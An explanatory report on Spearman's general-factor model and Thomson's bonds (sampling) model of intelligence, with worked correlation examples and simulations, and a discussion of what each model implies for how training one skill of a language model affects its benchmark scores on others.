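# Bonds and Sampling Models of Overlapping Subskills in Language Models

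## What is a general factor, and why does its cause matter for training?

A general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises the correlations among scores on a set of mental tests. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) reported that schoolboys who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in others, and argued that one common ability caused the pattern. Many psychologists still hold that view. Godfrey Thomson disputed it in 1916, showing that similar correlations can arise without a common ability if each test draws on many small, independent abilities and different tests share some of them. He later called these small abilities bonds.

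The dispute now extends to large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, because their scores on different tests also correlate. When a developer trains a model on one skill, the effect on its other skills depends partly on what causes these correlations.

### Correlation, factors and loadings

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores from the same people move together. It is 1 when the scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they show no linear trend, and negative when high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Here are some invented scores for five pupils on three tests.

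| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Eve | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Each test has a mean of 6. To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, we subtract 6 from each pupil's score on both tests, multiply the two differences, and add up the products, which gives 8. Dividing by 10, the sum of the squared differences on either test, gives a correlation of 0.8. The same steps give 0.6 for map reading with either vocabulary or arithmetic. The ranking of the pupils changes from test to test, but every pair of tests correlates positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

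A factor is an unobserved variable, estimated from the correlations, that represents something several tests have in common. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. The squared loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread of its scores around their mean) that the factor explains, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of variance explained across all the tests. A single factor fitted to the invented scores has loadings of 0.89 for vocabulary, 0.89 for arithmetic and 0.67 for map reading, and explains 68% of the variance.

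Many studies instead use principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible. Factor analysis models only the variance that tests share and leaves out what is specific to each. The two methods therefore give different figures. The first principal component of the same fifteen scores captures 78% of the variance, which is not directly comparable with a percentage from factor analysis.

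*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives 40 to 60% as the usual share of variance in human intelligence test scores that g explains. Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, puts the typical figure nearer a third, and doubts that its size means much either way. Whenever all the correlations in a set are positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test loads positively. It does not guarantee that this factor will explain much of the variance, but the factor usually does. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no underlying causes, and the leading factor explained 47% of the variance on average. He also ran the analysis on models of cars. The leading factor correlated positively with every attribute except fuel economy, and was in effect a measure of a car's size. It is a fair description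 of the cars, but not a physical part of them.

### Spearman's finding and his two-factor model

Spearman's best-known figures come from 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons. He had their places in the regular school examinations, which he adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical talent. He also measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could detect. "English" in his data meant all lessons taught in English, including history and geography. The table gives the correlations he observed, and its last row gives the loadings from a modern one-factor fit.

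| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, but Spearman was more struck by their order, which he called a hierarchy. Whichever subject is used for comparison, classics almost always correlates with it most strongly, followed by French and then English. Even musical talent correlates more strongly with classics than with the ability to tell tones apart. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", while whatever else each branch requires is specific to it. He declined to say what the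 function was, and his phrase "or group of functions" shows that he was more open to there being several than his later reputation suggests.

In modern notation, his two-factor model gives a person's score on test i as

zᵢ = aᵢg + sᵢ

where g is the person's level of general ability, aᵢ is the loading of the test, and sᵢ is a part specific to that test. (The two factors are g and s.) Put the scores and g on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that the specific parts correlate neither with g nor with one another. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 is then the average, over all people, of the product of their scores:

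(a₁g + s₁)(a₂g + s₂) = a₁a₂g² + a₁gs₂ + a₂gs₁ + s₁s₂

The average of g² is 1 and the last three terms average to zero, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, r₁₂ = a₁a₂. Among people with the same g, the tests would not correlate. For classics and music, the product is 0.96 × 0.65, or 0.62, and the observed correlation is 0.63. Each of the fifteen products is within 0.06 of the observed correlation.

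This also explains the hierarchy. If every correlation is a product of loadings, a test with a high loading will correlate more strongly than a test with a low one, whatever the third test may be. In the 1920s Spearman turned the regularity into a numerical check, the tetrad difference. For any four tests, it is

r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃

Under the model, both products equal a₁a₂a₃a₄, so their difference must be zero. The check needs at least four tests, because with three tests the model has three loadings to match only three correlations. With four tests, it has four loadings to match six correlations, so it can fail to fit.

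The correlations among classics, French, mathematics and music fit a single-factor model well. The three ways of pairing the subjects give correlation products of 0.423, 0.399 and 0.422, so no tetrad difference exceeds 0.025. French, English, mathematics and pitch fit less well, with products from 0.30 to 0.42. Neither result is strong evidence, because in a sample of 22 a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, enough to hide a real departure from the model or produce a spurious one.

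Spearman himself found an exception to the simple model. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the tests within each language correlated more closely than a common ability could explain, and he estimated that about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that pair. Psychologists now use the term "group factor" for a factor that some tests share but not all. Larger and more varied test batteries revealed many more group factors, and Shalizi regards the original model, in which g is the only thing tests have in common, as plainly refuted. Later models keep g as the leading factor and add group factors beneath it.

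Those successors still contain a statistical g, which is compatible with more than one cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates "psychometric g", a regularity in test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that explains why the scores correlate. Thomson could accept the regularity and deny the capacity. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes interpretations of g by causal direction. The most common interpretation is that g causes test performance, but it could also be a consequence, just as a price index follows from prices without setting them.

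### Language models as test-takers

The method carries over to AI with few changes, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test that gives AI systems a fixed set of tasks so that evaluators can compare their performance. Krakauer applied the method to a grid of published results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, taking the first principal component as the general factor. Only 42% of the cells had a score, and psychologists who administer their own tests seldom have so much missing data.

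Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the factor model for such data as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one model's scores, L contains the loadings, f contains the model's standing on each factor, and e is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. With a single factor, this is Spearman's equation. The general factor can be large. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

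Language models are an unusual population, however. Krakauer notes that developers design each model to improve on its predecessors, so early models do badly at everything and later ones do well. Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and laboratories tune them with known benchmarks in mind. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and that a model's size strongly influences its score on most tasks. People have no comparable design parameter. The nearest equivalent in Spearman's data is age, since older boys ranked higher in the school whatever their ability, and he adjusted the rankings to remove its effect. Without a similar adjustment for model size, a factor analysis of benchmark scores may recover little more than size.

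### What the cause implies for training

Language models have one advantage over schoolboys as test subjects, which is that a developer can train a single model on one task and test it on all the others before and after. Most of the training that matters here falls under three terms, which Bengio and colleagues define. In pretraining, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing power, a model learns patterns from a very large body of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on more data, to fit it to a particular task or to make it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones.

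Suppose one ability causes all the scores, as in Spearman's equation. Training that raises g by one standard deviation then raises each benchmark score by its loading, so a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 gains 0.9 standard deviations and one with a loading of 0.6 gains 0.6. Training that improves only the part specific to the trained task leaves the other scores unchanged. Most training would presumably do some of both. Whatever the mixture, gains on the untrained tasks should be proportional to their loadings, because training can affect those tasks only through g.

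If tasks instead draw on many small abilities, which this report calls subskills, the loadings are no longer enough to predict how training on one task will affect another. Imagine that arithmetic word problems require a model to parse sentences, keep track of quantities and multiply. A reading test also requires it to parse sentences, and a programming test requires it to keep track of quantities. Fine-tuning on word problems might improve only multiplication, which would raise neither of the other scores, or it might improve the tracking of quantities, which would raise the programming score but not the reading score. The two tests could respond differently even if they had identical loadings on g, because the effect depends on which subskills the training changed and which tasks use them.

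Group factors make this contrast somewhat less clear. Someone who believes in a causal g can add a factor for programming and arithmetic to explain why training improved one test score but not the other. The two accounts are easiest to tell apart when researchers predict, before training, which task scores will change.

A developer can't infer from benchmark correlations whether training a model on one skill will improve another, because the correlations describe differences between models, while training changes a single model. Height correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages, because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, two benchmarks may correlate at 0.9 across a hundred models because larger models do better on both, yet fine-tuning one of those models on the first benchmark might not change its score on the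 second.

The same considerations apply to removing a skill. A developer might want a model to stop giving useful help with making toxic chemicals but keep teaching ordinary chemistry. If both tasks depended on a single general ability and the removal worked by lowering it, the model would get worse at teaching chemistry, and also at unrelated subjects such as history and French. If the tasks share only some of their subskills, the damage to the teaching depends on how many they share and on whether the removal disables those or only the ones specific to the dangerous task.

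## How can independent abilities produce a general factor?

Spearman had considered whether group factors alone could produce his hierarchy and decided that they could not. If one group factor lay behind a set of language tests, another behind a set of number tests and a third behind a set of drawing tests, then tests within a set would correlate highly and tests from different sets hardly at all. The correlation table would show three separate blocks instead of one consistent order. Godfrey Thomson noticed that each test in this argument has only one group factor. If tests a, b and c share one factor, and tests c, d and e share another, then test c belongs to both sets and the blocks overlap.

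Thomson taught at Armstrong College in Newcastle and did not oppose mental testing. *Intelligence, Education, and Society* (Deary, Brett and colleagues, 2025) reports that he went on to develop dozens of ability tests for selecting school pupils and distribute them by the million, and that he argued with Spearman about the nature of intelligence for more than 20 years.

### The dice experiments

Thomson (1916) used dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* to keep psychological controversy out of his argument. A pupil's score on a test is the total of a particular set of dice. Some dice count towards several tests, and others towards only one. Throwing all the dice again gives the next pupil's scores.

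Suppose that two tests have l dice in common, that the first test has m further dice of its own, and that the second has k. Only the common dice make the two totals rise and fall together, so the covariance of the totals (the average product of their deviations from their means) is l times the variance of a single die. The variances of the totals are l + m and l + k times that of a single die. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

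r = l / √((l + m)(l + k))

One of Thomson's tests used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common. Their correlation is therefore 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.244.

Thomson built ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 were group factors, most of which counted towards two, three or four tests, and none towards more than five. For comparison, he built ten more tests on Spearman's plan, with 19 dice that counted towards every test and the rest towards only one test each. The two sets of correlations were almost the same. The first and second tests correlated at 0.867 in both sets, and the first and last at 0.112 without a general factor and 0.110 with one. The average difference between the sets was 0.016, and Thomson estimated that an investigator would need results from more than a thousand people to tell them apart.

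He and his students then threw the dice, 5,220 in all, to produce marks for an imaginary class of 36 boys. He tested these marks with Spearman's own criterion for a general factor, which measured how closely the columns of a correlation table rose and fell together. A perfect hierarchy scored 1, although a correction for sampling error could push the figure slightly higher. Only four of the 45 pairs of columns met Spearman's standard for inclusion. Those four averaged 1.04, and 1.01 on a stricter version of the criterion, so the marks met Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

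Thomson showed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors. He did not suggest that mental factors add up like dice, and he warned readers against inferring that general ability is a fiction. He wrote that its existence was "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

Spearman replied in the same issue of the journal, and Thomson conceded in a closing note that he had arranged the overlaps deliberately. His counterexample still holds, because a single arrangement is enough to show that a hierarchy does not prove a general factor. But if the aim is to explain real test scores, a sceptic can fairly ask why human minds would have such a convenient arrangement.

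### From arranged overlap to chance

Thomson then stopped arranging the overlaps and treated hierarchical order as a general problem in probability, in *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients* (1919). By 1920 he was arguing that a hierarchy should be expected if every performance draws on a random sample of small abilities. Miner's *Correlation*, a 1920 review of the statistical literature, reported that Thomson called this the Sampling Theory of Ability. Spearman complained in his autobiography that he had spent years answering critics who denied that the hierarchy occurred, only for Thomson to announce that it "could not help occurring". The passage is quoted in *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008).

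Thomson had also found errors in Spearman's criterion. Miner describes an artificial table with a true score of 0.59 that scored 1.00 on the criterion, partly because the rule for excluding columns tended to keep the ones that fitted. This weakens the evidence from the 1916 dice throws, because much less orderly tables would also have met such a lenient criterion. The comparison between the two theoretical tables does not depend on the criterion, so these errors do not affect it.

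The theory reached its final form in the 1950 and 1951 editions of Thomson's textbook, *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*. According to Tredoux (2025), who is critical of the theory, Thomson replaced the overlapping group factors with a large pool of bonds. Each test draws a certain fraction of the pool, which Thomson called the richness of the test. He worked through the case of a mind with only 12 bonds, which yielded 1,078,110 correlations, and noted that every one had been calculated.

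Thomson never said exactly what a bond is. The word was Edward Thorndike's, but Thomson used it for "some very simple aspect of the causal background" and invited readers to identify it with whatever they liked. Some bonds might be inherited and others acquired through education. Elsewhere he listed genes, pieces of information, practised skills and small habits of thought among the things that success in a test depends on. He denied that bonds must be separate atoms of the mind or that their effects must be additive. He thought that treating them all as equally important was a formality, because a continuous background can always be divided into smaller parts of equal weight.

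When he did suggest a physical counterpart, he chose pathways of neurons, which he took to be either active or inactive. A test with a high loading would then engage a large part of the brain. *g, a Statistical Myth* notes that this fitted a common view among neuroscientists of his day, that the brain has little specialisation by region, and that this view has since proved wrong. The mathematics does not depend on that view. The psychologist Arthur Jensen considered the theory too vague to be directly falsifiable. Almost anything can count as a bond, so it is hard to see what observation could show that there are none.

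Thomson also wavered over how far he and Spearman disagreed. In the 1950 edition he wrote that the dispute would disappear if everyone agreed that factors were only statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He added that g might still become real in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives. Tredoux found that these concessions were missing from the 1951 edition, with no note of the change.

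### Deriving the correlations

Suppose that the pool contains N bonds and that each person has some strength in each bond. Across people, these strengths vary independently of one another, each with a variance of 1. A person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the bonds that the test includes. Those bonds are chosen at random once for each test and are the same for everyone who takes it, so people's scores on a test differ only because their bond strengths differ.

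Test 1 includes any given bond with probability p₁, so it contains about p₁N bonds. Test 2 includes any given bond with probability p₂ and contains about p₂N. If the selection for one test has no influence on the selection for the other, a given bond is in both with probability p₁p₂, and the expected overlap is p₁p₂N bonds. Thomson's dice formula does the rest. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' sizes:

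r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

The size of the pool cancels out, leaving an expected correlation of √p₁ × √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the richnesses of the two tests. In Spearman's model the correlation is also a product of one number from each test, the loadings a₁ and a₂. The expected correlations are therefore exactly those of a single general factor on which each test's loading is the square root of its richness. A test that draws on 81% of the bonds has a loading of 0.9, and the general factor explains 81% of its variance.

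It follows that the tetrad differences vanish. For any four tests,

r₁₃r₂₄ − r₁₄r₂₃ = √(p₁p₃p₂p₄) − √(p₁p₄p₂p₃) = 0

because both terms contain the same four richnesses.

For example, four tests, A to D, might draw on a pool of 1,000 bonds with richnesses of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Tests A and B contain 800 and 500 bonds and have an expected overlap of 400, so their correlation is 400/√(800 × 500), or 0.632. The same calculation gives the other five correlations.

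| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with B | 0.632 | | | |
| Correlation with C | 0.566 | 0.447 | | |
| Correlation with D | 0.400 | 0.316 | 0.283 | |
| Loading on g | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.632 | 0.447 |

The correlations fall from left to right and from top to bottom, as in Spearman's table of school subjects. For the tetrad check, multiplying the correlation of A and B by that of C and D gives 0.632 × 0.283 = 0.179. Pairing A with C and B with D gives 0.566 × 0.316 = 0.179, and pairing A with D and B with C gives 0.400 × 0.447 = 0.179.

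Only 32 of the 1,000 bonds are expected to be common to all four tests (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1,000). If we add six more tests, each with a richness of 0.5, the expected number common to all ten falls to 0.5, but the correlations among the original four don't change. The general factor in these scores cannot be a bond that every test uses, because there may be no such bond.

### What the factor stands for

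In the model, the factor corresponds to a person's total strength across all N bonds. We can treat this total as the score on a test with a richness of 1, so a test with richness p correlates with it at √(p × 1) = √p, which is the test's loading. If we subtract from each test score the part that the total predicts, the expected correlation between the remainders of any two tests is zero.

Spearman, Thomson's opponent, held that the dice brought the general factor back in another form. According to Miner, Spearman's ally J. C. Maxwell Garnett argued that a perfect hierarchy implies either a single general factor or group factors made of countless interchangeable elements, and that one could still regard those elements as an underlying fund of brain energy. Tredoux similarly argues that each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so the model assumes what it should explain. He sees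 no reason to prefer many hypothetical little gs to one.

The general level of a Thomson mind is a total that summarises its bonds and has no effects of its own. Strengthening one bond raises scores only on the tests that include it, whereas raising Spearman's g raises every score. Thomson complained in 1949 that people took him to mean only that g was composite, when he meant that its causes were "an inextricable tangle". The two models differ about causes, but Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary found in *Measuring mental capacity* that they are statistically indistinguishable.

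Tredoux has a stronger objection to Thomson's claim that "the laws of probability alone" make the tetrad differences tend to zero. The result also requires a common pool of bonds that help on any test that includes them, and tests of a given richness. Most importantly, each test's bonds must be selected independently of the others'. Suppose that all 200 bonds of test D are among the 400 bonds of test C, as might happen if both were vocabulary tests. Their overlap rises from 80 bonds to 200 and their correlation from 0.283 to 0.707, while their expected correlations with A and B don't change. One side of the tetrad is now 0.632 × 0.707, or 0.447, and the other is still 0.179. Selecting bonds in clusters therefore produces group factors in addition to the single factor that random selection produces.

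### Two ways of drawing the bonds

A test can draw a fixed number of bonds at random from the pool, without replacement, or it can include each bond independently, with the same probability. In his notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi attributes the first method to Thomson's original model and observes that the second is much easier to analyse. The two methods give nearly the same results when the pool is large.

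In the example above, test B contains exactly 500 bonds under the first method. Under the second, it contains 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so the two methods differ only slightly. They would differ considerably if the pool had only ten bonds. Under the second method, test B would then contain five on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and about one such test in a thousand would contain none. The formula √(p₁p₂) gives the average correlation exactly under the first method and, if the pool is large, very nearly under the second.

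Under either method, the overlap in any one draw will differ somewhat from its expected value. When the tests have fixed sizes, the standard deviation of the correlation from draw to draw is

√((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (N − 1))

For tests B and C this is 0.017 with 1,000 bonds, so their correlation will usually be within a few hundredths of 0.447. With ten bonds it is 0.18, which could easily change the order of the correlations. The clean hierarchy therefore depends on having many bonds, and a mind with only a few independent abilities, sampled at random, would often not show it.

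### A simulation with 2,766 abilities

Shalizi first used random correlations, with no causes behind them, to show how easily a leading factor appears. In a second simulation in *g, a Statistical Myth*, he generated test scores from independent abilities. He used 11 tests, the number in a widely used adult intelligence scale, and a pool of 500 abilities that the tests could share. For each test he picked a random number between 1 and 500 and drew that many abilities from the pool. He picked a second number in the same range for how many abilities would be unique to that test. This came to 2,766 abilities in total. He gave 1,000 simulated people a random strength in each ability, added up the strengths each test used to get its score, and included a little measurement error.

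A single factor described 47.8% of the variance in the scores. Its loadings ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, although only three abilities were common to all 11 tests and each test depended on at least 232. Shalizi ran a standard test of whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations. The scores passed with a p-value of 0.71, meaning that data from a true one-factor model would fit worse about 71% of the time. With 500 abilities in the pool, the overlaps were too close to their expected values for the departures to show in a sample of 1,000 people.

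The formula closely matches these results once we account for the specific abilities, which weaken a test's connection with the pool. The expected loading becomes √p times the square root of the share of the test's abilities that come from the pool, where p is the fraction of the pool that the test uses. The table compares this prediction with Shalizi's results for five of the tests.

| Test | Abilities from the pool | Specific abilities | Predicted loading | Loading found |
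|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 478 | 28 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 154 | 78 | 0.452 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 229 | 473 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| 9 | 479 | 403 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 462 | 150 | 0.835 | 0.829 |

The predicted share of variance across all 11 tests is 47.7%, and the share found was 47.8%. Tests 1 and 9 draw almost equally on the pool, but test 9 has a lower loading because it has many more abilities of its own.

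The figure from that first run was above average. When Shalizi repeated the procedure 1,000 times, selecting new abilities each time, the factor described 29% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. This is close to the third he considers typical of real intelligence tests, but the agreement is not evidence for the model, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. If the tests had used no specific abilities, the average would have been about 50%.

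Shalizi doesn't offer the simulation as a serious model of the mind. He says its biggest fault is that the general factor comes out too cleanly. Scores from real intelligence tests fail the statistical test for a single factor that his artificial scores passed. He suspects that a more realistic version would let tests sample the pool unevenly, as the two vocabulary tests do.

### Abilities that help more on some tests than on others

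In Thomson's model, a bond counts fully towards a test or not at all, and it never lowers a score. McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, thought it unlikely that an ability would have the same effect on every task it influences, so he replaced these all-or-nothing contributions with continuous weights. Each simulated person had eight independent abilities, and their score on each of ten tests was a weighted sum of all eight plus random error.

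He drew the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and varied its mean. An ability is as likely to lower a test score as to raise it when the mean is 0, but raises scores on nearly every test when the mean is 1.8. He rescaled the weights to keep their typical size the same. For each mean, he generated 100 correlation tables, each from 2,000 simulated people. He also ran the simulation with one ability instead of eight.

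McFarland counted factors with a common rule that keeps each principal component whose variance is greater than a single test's. The table's last column shows how many components this rule kept in the 100 runs with eight abilities.

| Mean weight | Mean correlation, one ability | Mean correlation, eight abilities | Lowest correlation, eight abilities (average over runs) | Factors recovered from eight abilities |
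|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.53 | 3 in 12 runs, 4 in 70, 5 in 18 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.32 | 3 in 51 runs, 4 in 46, 5 in 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 1 in 11 runs, 2 in 64, 3 in 25 |
| 1.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1 in 90 runs, 2 in 10 |

The rule never found all eight abilities, so the number of factors was the wrong count of causes in every run. It usually found one factor when the abilities' effects were most consistent. The eight abilities also produced higher average correlations than the single ability once the mean weight was above zero. With one ability, a single negative weight makes a test correlate negatively with most of the others, whereas with eight, the positive weights usually outweigh an occasional negative one.

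McFarland's condition for a positive manifold is that each ability acts in a consistent direction across tests, which in practice means that it must mostly help. His example is freedom from distraction, which matters more for some tests than for others but seldom lowers scores. An ability that consistently lowered scores would also meet the condition mathematically, because we could relabel it as its opposite, for example by replacing distractibility with freedom from distraction.

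Unlike Thomson's dice, each of McFarland's eight abilities contributes to all ten tests, so a defender of general ability could accept the result and say that there are eight general abilities instead of one. Thomson's dice are better evidence that no cause needs to be general, since none of them counted towards more than half the tests. McFarland's simulation shows that the effect doesn't depend on equal weights and can occur even when some abilities hinder performance.

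Thomson's zero-or-one bonds always meet the consistency condition. When abilities can hinder as well as help, overlap no longer guarantees a correlation. Miner describes a 1919 paper by J. R. Thompson (not Thomson) on "interference factors", which help on one test and hinder on another. Suppose that two tests share 100 bonds, of which 50 raise both scores and 50 raise one score and lower the other by the same amount. The effects of the two halves on the correlation cancel, so the tests have zero correlation even if they share every bond they use.

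## Can test scores alone tell many bonds from one general ability?

Thomson used dice to show that a hierarchy of correlations does not prove that a general ability exists. The statistician David Bartholomew later went further and proved that no table of correlations can favour either model over the other. McFarland traces the proof to a 2007 publication by Bartholomew. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, repeated the proof and argued that the bonds model could compete with Spearman's on biological grounds as well.

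This follows because one formula gives the correlation between two tests as the product of their loadings, and the other gives it as the product of the square roots of their richnesses. If we fit a single factor to any set of scores, we can square each loading and call the result a richness. The table does this for Spearman's six school subjects.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
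|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Richness | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Both rows give the same fifteen correlations, so the two models miss the observed values by the same amounts. Testing more pupils would not tell the models apart, because a larger sample only estimates the same correlations more precisely. Looking more closely at the scores would not help either if they follow a normal distribution, because their means, variances and correlations then determine the whole distribution. A sum of many independent bonds is close to normal.

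Spearman and Thomson interpret the same 42% differently. For Spearman, it is the share of the variance in music scores that g accounts for, and an ability specific to music accounts for the rest. Thomson takes it as the share of the bonds that music uses, and his explanation needs no specific ability. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, quote Thomson's 1939 summary that "the tests are part of g, not g part of the tests".

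Evidence from families that g is heritable, which its defenders often cite, does not distinguish one general ability from many bonds either. Shalizi shows in *g, a Statistical Myth* that a sum of independent abilities would be heritable too. If genes account for half of the variance in every bond, they account for about half of the variance in any weighted sum of bonds, including the g that a psychologist extracts from test scores. He gives the example of height and the level of fat in the blood, which are both heritable, so their sum is heritable, but nobody would consider that sum a real trait.

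### Measuring a person's capacity

Spearman's model had one practical advantage, since psychologists knew how to use it to score each person's general ability. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary show how to do something similar with the bonds model, by fitting it to test scores and estimating what they call the power, or mental capacity, of a person's brain. They describe this as analogous but not equivalent to g, and illustrate the method on two data sets.

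In the simple model described above, the natural measure of capacity is a person's total strength across all the bonds. We estimate it with a weighted sum of the person's standardised scores. Each test's weight is proportional to √p/(1 − p), where p is the test's richness, so richer tests count for more. For the four tests A to D, with richnesses of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the best weights are 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.08. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean on test A and average on the others therefore has an estimated capacity 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. Across people, the estimate has a correlation of 0.92 with the true total.

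A follower of Spearman who estimated g from the same scores would use the same weights as Thomson and get the same answer. Both would expect some error. In Spearman's model, the error comes from the specific abilities, which also affect the scores. In Thomson's, it comes from the tests counting some bonds several times and missing others.

When a single factor does not fit a battery of tests, Spearman's successors add further dimensions of ability. Using the bonds model, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary instead suppose that the brain makes several passes through the test items. On this account, the extra numbers from the analysis describe the items and not the people.

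### Spearman's objection about individual differences

Spearman argued in 1927 that random sampling of bonds would leave no room for differences between people. Tredoux takes this as a sign that Spearman had given the theory only intermittent attention, but the difficulty is real. A sum of many independent parts varies little relative to its size. If everyone's score on a test were the total of 400 dice, the average score would be 1,400 and the standard deviation 34, so about two-thirds of people would be within 2.5% of the average. With 40,000 dice, the same share would be within 0.25%.

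One reply is that correlations do not depend on the size of the spread. Psychologists standardise scores before comparing them, and a spread of 34 points is enough to rank people if the measurement error is much smaller. This answers the objection for correlations, but not if some people really are several times as good at a task as others.

Thomson replied that people might differ in the average quality of their bonds, or in how much that quality varies. Tredoux considers this hand-waving. *Measuring mental capacity* adds that the model does not require everyone to have the same number of bonds, although Spearman appears to have assumed it does.

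These replies allow for larger differences between people, but they can bring back something close to Spearman's g. Suppose the strength of each bond is the sum of a general level, shared by all of a person's bonds, and an independent part. Let the independent part have a variance of 1 and the general level a variance between people of only 0.01. Now take two tests that each use 500 bonds and have none in common. The general level adds 500² × 0.01, or 2,500, to the variance of each score and to their covariance, while the independent parts add only 500 to each variance. The correlation is 2,500/3,000, or 0.83, even though the tests share no bonds. The same problem arises if some people have more bonds and this helps them on every test. Thomson's theory is therefore a real alternative to Spearman's only if the bonds vary independently, or very nearly so.

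### Is richness just a loading with another name?

Tredoux argues against Thomson that if the two models always fit equally well, it is because they are the same model. A test's richness is the square of its loading, and Thomson put it into the model by assumption. Chance decides which bonds a test uses, but the expected correlations depend only on the richnesses, so chance cannot explain why classics has a higher loading than pitch discrimination.

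He is right about this, although Spearman's model does not explain it either. But richness is the fraction of the bonds that a test uses, so if we knew what the bonds were, we could count them and compare the result with the test's loading on g. We could also count the bonds that two tests share, which we can't learn from their loadings. The complaint that richness is only a new name holds until someone can count the bonds.

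Tredoux makes more specific objections to bonds as an account of how the mind works. He thinks that saying a demanding test uses more bonds only means that hard things take more brains. Complex problems usually have steps that depend on one another, so using more bonds at once isn't enough to solve them. Something has to organise the steps, and the model leaves this out. This is a fair criticism of any model that simply adds up its bonds. He also argues that ability should grow in proportion to the number of bonds, yet brain size and intelligence correlate at only about 0.4 among adults. This argument is weaker, because a correlation measures how closely the points fit a line, not how steep the line is, and Thomson never said that bonds were proportional to brain volume.

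Others accept that there may be many bonds but argue that g would be just as real. The psychologist Cyril Burt wrote in 1940 that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel, even if it consists of innumerable grains. Deary and colleagues agree with Burt that Thomson's mature theory may have been another way of stating Spearman's. A similar argument is that the rocks in a pile have independent weights, but the pile still has a total weight, which it would be strange to call a statistical illusion.

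A person's total strength across all the bonds is a real and useful quantity. An employer choosing someone for an unknown task could do no better than to pick the person with the highest total. But the total weight of a pile of rocks can also have an effect of its own, such as breaking a cart's axle, no matter which rocks are in the pile. In Thomson's model, the total strength of the bonds has no such effect, because each test draws on only its own selection of bonds.

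Deary and colleagues suggest that g could be both a consequence and a cause. Many features of the brain, some of them uncorrelated, might together affect its efficiency, which might then affect performance on every test. Jensen (1998), in *The g Factor*, also leaves open whether g has one cause in the brain or several. So g may well have many causes on either account, and the bonds and general-ability accounts disagree over whether each cause affects all the tests or only some.

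### Could any evidence refute the theory?

Jensen complains that the theory is too vague to refute. He quotes the psychometrician Jane Loevinger, who wrote that it "does not make any assertion to which evidence is relevant", but adds that one could probably say the same of Spearman's "mental energy".

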